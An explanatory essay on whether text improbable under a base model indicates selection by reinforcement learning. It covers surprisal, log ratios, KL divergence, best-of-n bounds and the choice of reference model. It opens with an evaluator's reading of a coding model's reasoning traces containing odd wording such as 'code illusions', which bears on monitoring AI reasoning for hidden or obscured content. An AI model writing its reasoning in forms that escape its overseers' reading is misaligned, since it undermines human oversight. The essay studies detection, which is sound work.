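# Detecting optimisation pressure from outputs that are improbable under a base model

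## The question and the quantities it uses

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further, by imitation of example texts or by reinforcement learning, to produce the *trained model* that people use. Reinforcement learning is a *selecting process*, meaning that it makes some outputs more frequent because they scored well on a criterion. An output that the base model would almost never have produced therefore looks like evidence of selection, but it is hard to establish whether it is evidence, and of what.

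In November 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, was testing OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and read some of its reasoning traces (the working text the model produces before its answer). One trace concerns a batch of 117 programming problems, 76 of which came with a known solution in the language Rust. The model considered not compiling those solutions, to save time, and wrote that some might be invalid "due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are Rust's software packages, but "code illusions" is not an established term. METR classified the phrase as "non-standard language" and found several more instances of such language among 81 transcripts, similar to ones it had seen from GPT-5.

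Programmers do not write "code illusions", so a model that had only learned to predict human text should almost never write it either. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not released the base model and outsiders cannot score the phrase under it. Even if the guess is right, the oddness of the phrase does not establish that reinforcement learning introduced it or that it helped to earn reward.

### From token probabilities to KL divergence

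Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Lecture slides by Princeton NLP (2026) illustrate this with "the cat sat on the mat". With w₁ for the first word, w₂ for the second and so on, and a bar meaning "given", the product is:

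P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(w₆ | w₁, …, w₅)

If the six factors are 0.05, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is one in a million, even though the sentence is ordinary. These figures, like those in the other worked examples here, are invented.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people take logarithms. The *surprisal* of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in nats for the natural logarithm and in bits for base 2. The cat sentence has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, so it is easy to see how much each token contributed.

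*Perplexity* corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Here, 13.8 nats over six tokens is 2.3 nats each, and e to the power 2.3 is about 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If "refrigerator", with a probability of 0.00001, replaces "mat", the perplexity of the sentence rises from 10 to 46. A single improbable word has much less effect on the perplexity of a long trace. In a 600-token text that otherwise averages 2.3 nats per token, the same substitution raises perplexity from 10 to only about 10.2.

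Neither quantity involves the trained model, but the *log ratio* does. It is the log-probability of a text under the trained model minus its log-probability under the base model. If the base model gives "illusions" after "code" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 100, the surprisals are 11.5 and 4.6 nats. The log ratio is then 6.9 nats, which means the word is a thousand times more probable under the trained model. A text can have a very high surprisal under the base model and a log ratio of zero if it is just as improbable under the trained model.

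A log ratio belongs to one text. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) belongs to a pair of models and is the log ratio averaged over the trained model's own outputs. With p for the trained model and q for the base model:

KL = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all possible outputs y

Suppose the next word is either "wait" or something else, and the base model gives "wait" a probability of 10% while the trained model gives it 50%. The divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. Averaging over the base model's outputs and inverting the ratio gives 0.37 nats, so the direction matters when comparing figures from different papers. For instance, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines drift with the reference first, averaging over human language rather than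 the model's output.

KL is an average, so rare oddities barely change it. A phrase with a log ratio of 6.9 nats that appears in one output per thousand adds about 0.007 nats.

All of these numbers also depend on the text that precedes the output, and changing the prompt can make the same sentence much more or less probable. "The probability under the base model" is therefore shorthand for the probability under a *reference distribution*, which is the base model together with the prompt, template and sampling settings used to score the output.

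### What each kind of training does to the probabilities

Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the next token over the training collection. It raises the probability of text that resembles that collection, bad arguments and spelling mistakes included, and no step measures whether a continuation is useful. So base models continue documents rather than answer questions. Sullivan and Koller gave school mathematics problems to three small base models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters). After giving an answer, all three carried on with new questions and answers until they hit the length limit.

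*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the pretraining objective on different texts. It raises the probability of each token in a set of example outputs, so the model also learns the wording of any reasoning they contain. This can change probabilities at many positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model, measuring how much their next-token distributions differed at each position in a solution. SFT shifted the distribution at far more positions than reinforcement learning did. Imitation does not itself select outputs, but it can pass on the results of selection if someone chose the examples because they scored well or took them from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

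Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check, usually of the final answer, supplies the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes an "advantage" for each by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the answer. Many recipes add a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, though a variant called DAPO drops it.

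The changes from reinforcement learning are often concentrated in a few places and are sometimes mundane. Meng and colleagues found that more than 83% of token positions showed almost no shift from the base model under DAPO, and more than 98% under a more conservative recipe. For the Qwen model in Sullivan and Koller's experiments, about two-thirds of the improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Reinforcement learning also doesn't generally make outputs improbable under the base model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the base model's perplexity on responses fell during RLVR.

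Selection can also happen without training. In *best-of-n* sampling, someone draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The model's weights don't change, but the outputs an observer sees come from a different distribution.

### Difference, selection and target

The tempting argument about "code illusions" runs three claims together:

- *Difference*: the trained model gives this output, or this feature of it, a different probability from the base model.
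- *Selection*: a selecting process caused that difference.
- *Target*: this particular feature was what the process favoured.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Measurement can establish a difference. Selection is a causal claim about the training history, and the obvious alternative explanations are other things that happened to the model, such as imitation of new texts. The target claim requires evidence that the feature raised the score, or at least that the process favoured it over alternatives. A change that training caused but that its criterion did not favour is an *unselected change*.

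The word "wait" is a good example because its history is unusually well documented. Reasoning models write it before they re-check a step, and many people have credited reinforcement learning with teaching them to do so. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in the outputs of OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. On competition mathematics problems, it occurred about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and about 12.7 times after reinforcement learning, a roughly three-hundredfold increase.

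In OLMo-3, most of the rise came before reinforcement learning. The word's rate had already reached 4.0 after mid-training, a late stage of next-token prediction on more specialised data, including reasoning traces. It was about 5 when reinforcement learning began. Imitation of data therefore multiplied the rate by more than a hundred, and reinforcement learning multiplied it by two and a half. Someone who compared only the first and last rates would have wrongly credited the entire rise to reinforcement learning.

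Results from other models are similar. Kou and colleagues looked at 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, when 14 models whose bases lacked the word were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began to use it. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a very rare word common, though, because in the remaining run the base produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens and the trained model produced it 0.29 times per thousand, over a hundred times as often. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in that base, whose pretraining data may have included reasoning traces.

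The two-and-a-half-fold rise of "wait" in OLMo-3 did happen during reinforcement learning. Selection is a fair description of that process, but whether "wait" was its target is still open. A different recipe applied to the same base did not multiply the word, and the other runs show that accuracy can rise without it. Writing "wait" may have led to corrections, which led to right answers, or the word may have tended to occur in responses that were right for other reasons and risen with them. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) calls such by-products "spandrels", after the evolutionary term, and lists them as one of six possible causes of strange wording. The word's frequency is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

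The public evidence for "code illusions" is thinner at every step. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* points out that "illusions" and a few other odd words recur in the traces of three OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and suggests that these models may share a base model. If they do, they are not three independent pieces of evidence that reinforcement learning favours the word.

### What the observer has access to

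How far anyone can get with these claims depends on what they can see.

With the least access, an observer has only outputs from the trained model and some base model to score them with. The observer can still compute surprisal under the base model and count how often features occur. Kou and colleagues worked entirely from sampled text, across 120 models and checkpoints. Counting works for short recurring features but not for a particular sentence. One of their base models produced no "wait" in 424,454 tokens, which puts its rate below roughly 7 per million tokens with 95% confidence, but the rate could be one in a million or one in a billion. The observer also can't compute the log ratio of any single output, since that requires the trained model's probabilities.

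If the developer has not released the right base model, even the surprisal has to be computed with a substitute model. METR had an interface with visible reasoning traces and written assurances from OpenAI, including that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR says it did not independently verify these assurances. Comparing two trained models is often easier than comparing either with its base. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* cites a count in which 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5. The count shows that the models differ, but it can't be used to identify which training stage caused the difference.

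An observer with token probabilities from both models can do much more. They can feed the same text to each model, compute the log ratio of a single output, estimate KL divergence by averaging over samples, and find the positions where the models' predictions differ. Meng and colleagues did this kind of analysis. The full distribution over the vocabulary is unwieldy, so they mostly compared truncated versions that kept only the more likely tokens.

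With the weights of both models, anyone can measure how much their probabilities differ, so the difference claim is trivial and doesn't need an improbable output to support it. The remaining questions are about selection and target, and the weights help with these because they allow experiments. Sullivan and Koller trained each of their three base models both by SFT and by RLVR, with five random seeds for each combination, to compare what imitation and reward did to the same starting point. Without the original data and reward, though, such a rerun shows what a process can do to a base model, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened to a given trained model. Intermediate checkpoints are the best evidence of what happened. Kou and colleagues could date the arrival of "wait" in OLMo-3 only because its developers had published its checkpoints.

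## Why low probability alone is not evidence of selection

Almost every long text has a tiny probability under a base model, including texts the model itself writes. If a base model's outputs are 400 tokens long and average 2 nats of surprisal per token, a typical output has a surprisal of 800 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 10³⁴⁷. If the model runs again on the same prompt, it will write a different text that is about as improbable, even though nobody selected either one.

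*The Argument from Design*, a Princeton University course page, makes the same point with a device that colours each square of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid black or white. If the device colours the squares at random, every possible picture has a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, including whatever jumble appears on the first run. Some picture had to appear and all were equally improbable, so the improbability of this one is no reason to doubt that the colouring is random.

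Perplexity removes the effect of length, but a text with high perplexity might still come from a bad typist or a program that picks characters at random, rather than from a selecting process. Deciding between these sources requires estimating how probable the text is under each one.

### Comparing hypotheses

The usual statement of this requirement is the *law of likelihood*. An observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if A gives it a higher probability than B does, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here, the ratio is:

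likelihood ratio = P(output | selection) / P(output | base model)

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 800 nats under the base model. If its surprisal under the selection hypothesis is 790 nats, the likelihood ratio is e to the power 10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of selection. If both surprisals are 800 nats, the text is not evidence either way. If the surprisal under selection is 810 nats, the text counts against selection by about 22,000 to 1, even though the base model would almost never have written it.

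The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002), used this reasoning against the Intelligent Design movement, which argues that organisms are too improbable to be products of unguided natural processes. If something happens that a hypothesis rules out completely, the hypothesis is false. This inference is called modus tollens. Sober argues that it has no probabilistic version, because a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself. He holds that evidence is always a comparison between hypotheses, so a defender of design also has to estimate how probable the organism would be if there were a designer. That is difficult without knowing what the designer wanted.

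Selection for brevity, for correct answers and for flattery would each make different texts probable, so "selection" alone doesn't give a text a single probability to compare with its probability under the base model. An observer who doesn't know the criterion has to average the likelihood ratio over the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible criteria. One would make a certain phrase 150 times as probable, and the other 999 would not change its probability. The averaged likelihood ratio is (150 + 999) / 1,000, or about 1.15, which is almost no evidence of selection. Someone who sees the phrase, picks the one criterion that fits and reports a ratio of 150 greatly overstates the evidence.

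A high likelihood ratio for selection over the base model shows only that selection is the better explanation of the two. For a phrase like "code illusions", the ratio between selection and imitation could be close to 1 even though the ratio of either one to the base model is enormous.

An output's surprisal under the base model sets a ceiling on its log ratio, because no probability exceeds 1. A word with a base probability of 1 in 4 has a surprisal of 1.4 nats, so no later training can give it a log ratio above 1.4. A word with a surprisal of 11.5 nats can provide much stronger evidence. A low base probability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for strong evidence of selection. For a text of 400 tokens, the ceiling is around 800 nats, which is too high to rule anything out.

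### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

There is a well-known proposal for turning improbability into a measure of optimisation. It comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a blog post called *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure avoids the problem of the random picture by asking about a set of outcomes instead of a single one. It starts from a preference ordering, which is a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best. One takes every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved, adds up their probabilities in the absence of optimisation, and converts the total into bits:

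optimisation power = log₂ [1 / P(an outcome at least as good)]

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation, because only a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

Suppose we prefer correct answers from a language model, and the base model solves a certain problem one time in four. Any correct answer then has 2 bits of optimisation power. Its surprisal might be 800 nats (1,154 bits), but nearly all of that comes from incidental wording choices that don't affect its rank in the preference ordering. A garbled wrong answer could have a surprisal of 3,000 nats and still have 0 bits of optimisation power, because every possible output is at least as good. If we preferred wrong answers, the correct answer would have 0 bits. Surprisal can be calculated from a text and a model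 alone, but optimisation power also requires a preference ordering.

Yudkowsky saw that this creates a problem when the ordering is unknown. Any random-looking pattern of 30 coin flips could be exactly what some mind wanted, so an observer who chooses the ordering afterwards can give any pattern 30 bits. His answer is that positing a mind with a goal must shorten the total description of what we observe, including the description of the goal. Naming an arbitrary pattern of 30 flips as the goal takes about 30 bits and saves about 30, so the total gets no shorter. A run of 30 heads has a much shorter description. For such cases, Yudkowsky also requires that no better description leaves out the optimiser. "The coin always comes up heads" covers the run just as well as "the coin wants to come up heads", without positing an optimiser.

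*Measuring Optimization Power* also claims that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the post objected that this resembles a common fallacy about p-values. The measure uses the probability of doing *at least* this well without an optimiser, but the likelihood ratio compares the probability of the exact outcome under each hypothesis. Suppose we know that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome of 10 bits. The chance of doing at least that well without an optimiser is 1 in 1,024. But an optimiser would have reached at least 100 bits, so the outcome is evidence against an optimiser.

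The objection is correct, but the commenter also noted that the measure does work when an optimiser is equally likely to reach any number of bits. If the range is 0 to 100 bits, the density at 10 bits is 0.01 per bit with an optimiser and 0.00068 without one, a likelihood ratio of about 15. This favours an optimiser, but much less strongly than 1,024 to 1 would. An outcome below about 6 bits favours chance.

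The measure also has an exact meaning as a log ratio for one selecting process, rewind-and-repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure, which draws outputs from a model until one reaches a threshold score. If a share w of the base model's outputs reaches the threshold, the procedure makes every passing output 1/w times as probable and reduces the probability of every failing output to zero. The log ratio of a passing output is ln(1/w), which is Yudkowsky's measure evaluated at the threshold, in nats instead of bits. A threshold that one output in 1,024 reaches gives 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. With a threshold at 100 bits, a 10-bit output would have a probability of zero, as in the commenter's example.

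A high score on the measure also doesn't mean that the outcome was hard to achieve. Suppose a user asks a model for a weather diary in which it rains on the 14th, is sunny on the 15th, and so on, with the weather specified for each of 30 days. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, about one diary in a billion would match by chance, so a match scores 30 bits. But each day's weather is ordinary, and the model only has to copy the list. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a similar objection using two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the measure gives their outcomes very different scores.

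In the diary example, the 30 bits come from the user's request and mostly disappear if the base model sees the same request. The commenter who gave the buttons example argued that working out the right default distribution is the whole problem. Language models are an unusually good case because anyone with access to the base model and the prompt can compute a default distribution, although there is usually more than one candidate.

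### Selected outputs can look more probable

An output's low probability under the base model may not be evidence of selection. Selection can also make the trained model's outputs *more* probable under the base model than the base model's own outputs are.

To see why, write p for the trained model and q for the base model. The base surprisal of any output y splits into two parts:

−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(y) / q(y)]

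The first part is the surprisal of the output under the trained model, and the second is the log ratio. Now average both sides over the trained model's outputs. The average of −log p(y) is the *entropy* of the trained model, which measures how varied its outputs are. The average log ratio is the KL divergence. So:

average base surprisal of the trained model's outputs = entropy of the trained model + KL divergence

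For the base model's own outputs, the KL divergence is zero and the average surprisal is just the base model's entropy. Suppose that this is 800 nats for 400 tokens, and that training cuts the entropy to 300 nats while adding a KL divergence of 60:

| | Base model's outputs | Trained model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 800 nats | 300 nats |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 nats | 60 nats |
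| Average base surprisal | 800 nats | 360 nats |
| Average per token | 2.0 nats | 0.9 nats |
| Perplexity under the base model | 7.4 | 2.5 |

A test for selection that flags high perplexity under the base model would miss the trained model's outputs, because their perplexity is unusually low. But when their probabilities under both models are compared, the log ratio averages 60 nats, which favours the trained model by about 10²⁶ to 1.

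The trained model's outputs are each more probable under the base model than a typical base output, yet they are strong evidence that the base model didn't write them, because there are far fewer of them. In the simplest version of the example, the trained model chooses evenly among e³⁰⁰ texts, and the base model gives each of them a probability of e⁻³⁶⁰. Their total probability under the base model is e⁻⁶⁰, so it would almost never write any of them. A typical base output is much less probable individually, but there are about e⁸⁰⁰ texts like it.

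In general, training raises the average base surprisal only if the KL divergence is larger than the fall in entropy. In the example, the divergence would have to exceed 500 nats. Whether real reinforcement learning raises or lowers the average has to be measured, but the perplexity results in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* suggest that it lowers the average in some cases.

A criterion can also favour probable text directly. In one experiment, Beirami and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to a Gemma model and scored each response by its log-probability under that same model, so the procedure always selected the most probable of the n responses. In another, they gave higher scores to shorter responses, which usually have lower total surprisal because fewer tokens contribute to it. Both procedures involve selection, but neither would produce outputs that look improbable.

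### How little one output can show about best-of-n

A single output provides only weak evidence of mild selection. This is easy to prove for best-of-n sampling, because it can raise the probability of any text only up to a strict limit.

Draw n outputs independently from the base model q and keep the one with the highest score. For a particular text y to be the one we keep, at least one of the draws must have produced it. Each draw does so with probability q(y), so the chance that any of them does is at most n times q(y). With p now standing for the distribution of the outputs we keep:

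p(y) ≤ n × q(y), so log [p(y) / q(y)] ≤ log n

The proof makes no assumption about the scoring criterion. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) both use this bound as a step in longer proofs.

For n = 64, the log ratio is at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats. A single output can therefore favour best-of-64 over ordinary sampling by at most 64 to 1, however improbable the text is. If the prior probability of best-of-64 is 1%, one output can raise it to at most 39%.

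The average evidence is weaker still. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which they credit to earlier work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of base outputs that score no higher than the one we keep. If every individual output is very improbable, the log ratio is close to ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the highest-scoring of n random draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages about ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, this is ln 64 − 63/64 = 3.17 nats. The average grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues give about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

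Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is an upper bound, not the exact value that much of the literature had assumed. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, but that output's probability can only rise from one half to one. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit. They found the same problem with real prompts that have few plausible answers. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at n of around 20. The formula is accurate for long and varied texts, because its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most probable output. With n = 64 and no output more probable than one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats.

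These few nats are small compared with the chance variation in a text's total surprisal. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the total for a 400-token text has a standard deviation of 2 × √400 = 40 nats. If the average total is 800 nats, about 95% of the base model's own outputs would fall between 720 and 880 nats. (Real token surprisals aren't independent, so the true spread could be larger or smaller.) The log ratio accounts for at most 4.16 nats of the base surprisal of a best-of-64 output, which is too little to detect from the total for one text.

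Collecting more texts doesn't necessarily help an observer who has only surprisals. If the score is independent of surprisal, best-of-64 selection leaves the distribution of surprisals unchanged, so no number of samples would reveal it. The average stays at 800 nats. Since average surprisal is entropy plus KL divergence, and the KL divergence is 3.17 nats, the entropy must fall by 3.17 nats.

The opposite extreme is a score that favours surprisal. The most surprising of 64 base outputs is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations, or some 90 nats, above the mean. This shift is visible but stays within the 64-to-1 limit, because the base model produces a text that surprising about once in a hundred draws without any selection.

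An observer who has the scoring function can estimate u for each output, compute its log ratio, and sum the log ratios if the outputs are independent. Ten outputs from best-of-64 would give about 32 nats on average, which is overwhelming evidence. So an observer who knows what the selection was for can detect mild selection from a modest number of outputs, even when it may be undetectable from surprisal alone.

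### What reinforcement learning allows

Best-of-n can't raise the probability of a text by more than a factor of n, but reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. Best-of-n would need at least e⁶⁰ draws, or about 10²⁶, to reach a log ratio of 60 nats. How much reinforcement learning can raise the probability depends on the reward and on whether training penalises moving away from the starting model.

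With a penalty, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β is a number that the developer chooses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the exact optimum of this objective. If r(y) is the reward of a text and the base model q is the reference, the optimum is:

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

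Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also writes out the proof, which rearranges the objective for any model p into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. Since β log Z doesn't depend on p, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

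Taking logarithms gives the log ratio of any text at the optimum:

log [p*(y) / q(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

A text's log ratio can be large only if its reward is high relative to β and such rewards are rare under the base model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. If the base model is right half the time, a correct answer has a log ratio of only 0.69 nats, because the probabilities of correct answers already add up to one half and can at most double. If the base model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the log ratio is 8.8 nats. At one success in a million, it is just under 10 nats, the maximum for this β. In general, if s is the share of the base model's answers that are correct, the log ratio can't exceed either 1/β or ln(1/s). With a graded reward whose scores span 10 points, and the same β, the limit rises to 100 nats.

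At this optimum, all correct answers to a problem gain by the same factor, and so does any odd phrase within them. If the base model solves a problem half the time, no phrase in its solutions can become more than twice as common, even if the phrase appears only in correct ones. A hundredfold rise, like the one Kou and colleagues found for "wait" in a single run, would require problems that the base model solved less than 1% of the time, or training that ended somewhere other than at this optimum. (This leaves aside changes in the length of the outputs.)

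Many runs do end elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimum is a model that produces only the text with the highest reward, a failure they call distribution collapse. If there is one such text, its probability rises to 1 and its log ratio equals its entire base surprisal, which could be 800 nats. If many texts tie for the highest reward, as they do when the reward depends only on the final answer, the objective doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them. Training could then concentrate it on a few correct solutions with peculiar wording, and their log ratios could be hundreds of nats even though equally good solutions without that wording were available.

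Developers normally stop well before collapse, so neither optimum describes a real model exactly. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments and found that KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When they did add a penalty, it affected the true quality of the outputs much as stopping earlier did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that strong penalties in theory permit only a modest update to the base model, but that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

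KL divergence is still a common unit of optimisation effort. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures effort as a KL budget and uses it to predict how much performance will improve. This is reasonable when the method is held fixed, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result. They point out that some changes to a model increase the divergence without increasing the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. A log ratio of 60 nats is therefore very strong evidence that the output came from the trained model, but some or all of those nats may come from changes that did not increase the reward.

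## Choosing the base model and the context to score against

The tester chooses both the base model and the context in which it scores texts, and the choice can reverse the result. So far, we have treated both as fixed.

After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 uses the word "wait" more often than its earlier checkpoints did. The increase is 5.8 nats relative to the checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage, 1.2 nats relative to the mid-trained checkpoint, and 0.9 nats relative to the model that entered reinforcement learning. These are logarithms of frequency ratios, not log ratios of single texts. A tester who flags anything above 3 nats would flag "wait" only with the pretraining checkpoint as the reference.

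All three figures are correct. Scoring against the pretraining checkpoint measures the effect of everything that came later, including imitation, while scoring against the model that entered reinforcement learning measures the effect of reinforcement learning alone. For the selection claim, the later checkpoint is usually the better choice, as long as no selection process had already shaped it.

### "Base" models that reinforcement learning has already shaped

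Researchers often use "base model" for whatever model a training run started from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started from pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-7B. For programming, the starting models included an instruction-tuned Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They explain that open-source projects avoid starting from a purely pretrained model on such tasks because training is unstable and works less well. Their comparison still isolates the effect of RLVR, the stage they wanted to measure.

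DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs, starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same series. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this smaller model ProRL's base model and uses it to score reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition that neither the smaller model nor ProRL solved, R1's traces had a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude's had 8.76. On some other problems, R1's perplexity was as low as 1.17. The two models' traces may differ in length and format, which could explain part of the gap, but a model trained on R1's outputs should assign a high probability to R1's writing.

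With such a reference, even the log ratio misses selection. Suppose a phrase has a probability of one in a million under the original Qwen model, 1% under the distilled model and 2% under the final ProRL model. Its log ratio is 0.7 nats against the distilled model and 9.9 nats against the original. The other 9.2 nats come from distillation, and some or all of them may reflect selection during R1's training.

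ProRL also periodically resets the reference for its KL penalty. The penalty then measures distance from a recent copy of the model instead of the starting point, so the limit of 1/β on the log ratio applies separately to each stretch between resets. Suppose β = 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At the optimum of the first stretch, the model solves it 2.2% of the time. If the developer resets the reference there and trains to the new optimum, the success rate rises to 99.8%. A correct answer then has a log ratio of 3.8 nats against the current reference and 13.8 nats against the starting model. KL figures from a training log can be misleading if the reference isn't specified.

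Going back to a mid-trained checkpoint doesn't necessarily avoid optimisation pressure. *ExpRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning as a form of mid-training, followed by another stage of reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from such a pipeline could be labelled "mid-trained" even though reinforcement learning had already shaped its outputs.

### Selection in the pretraining data

Even the earliest checkpoint may have learned from selected text, because pretraining data now includes text written by trained models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1, learned only from web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. However, some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also included many reasoning traces.

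DeepSeek-V3-Base is, by another measure, one of the cleaner base models available. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models without a template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so they called it "nearly pure". The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the mathematical versions on questions joined to their answers, which would make these base models resemble models that have had SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions and their habit of reflecting on their own work to synthetic pretraining data. The developers have not disclosed that data, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

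In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data they had chosen. Most of their mixtures combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisably different formats. GPT-3.5 wrote TinyGSM as short programs, Mixtral wrote OpenMathInstruct1 as code in a different style, and an instruction-tuned Llama wrote OpenMathInstruct2 in ordinary prose. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

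Across mixtures, the model repeatedly converged on one format from pretraining and largely dropped the others. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass over the training problems, it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM format. Since that format started at 28%, its log ratio cannot exceed ln(1/0.28), or 1.3 nats. Reinforcement learning certainly caused this change, because the experimenters ran it themselves, but a test for improbable outputs would not flag the format.

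A different reference model would lead to the opposite mistake. A tester without access to this base model might substitute one trained only on the mathematical documents. TinyGSM solutions are programs that usually repeat the question in a comment at the top, and a model that had never been trained on this format would probably assign it a very low probability. The tester would then wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had produced the format, when it came from GPT-3.5.

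The starting frequencies also did not determine which format the model converged on. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data, the model began with a similar split between the formats. This time it converged on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell.

### Prompts, templates and examples

The second choice is what context to put before the output. On a web page, a bare question might precede an answer, another question or an advertisement, so a base model spreads its probability over all of them. Adding a few words of context can change these probabilities considerably.

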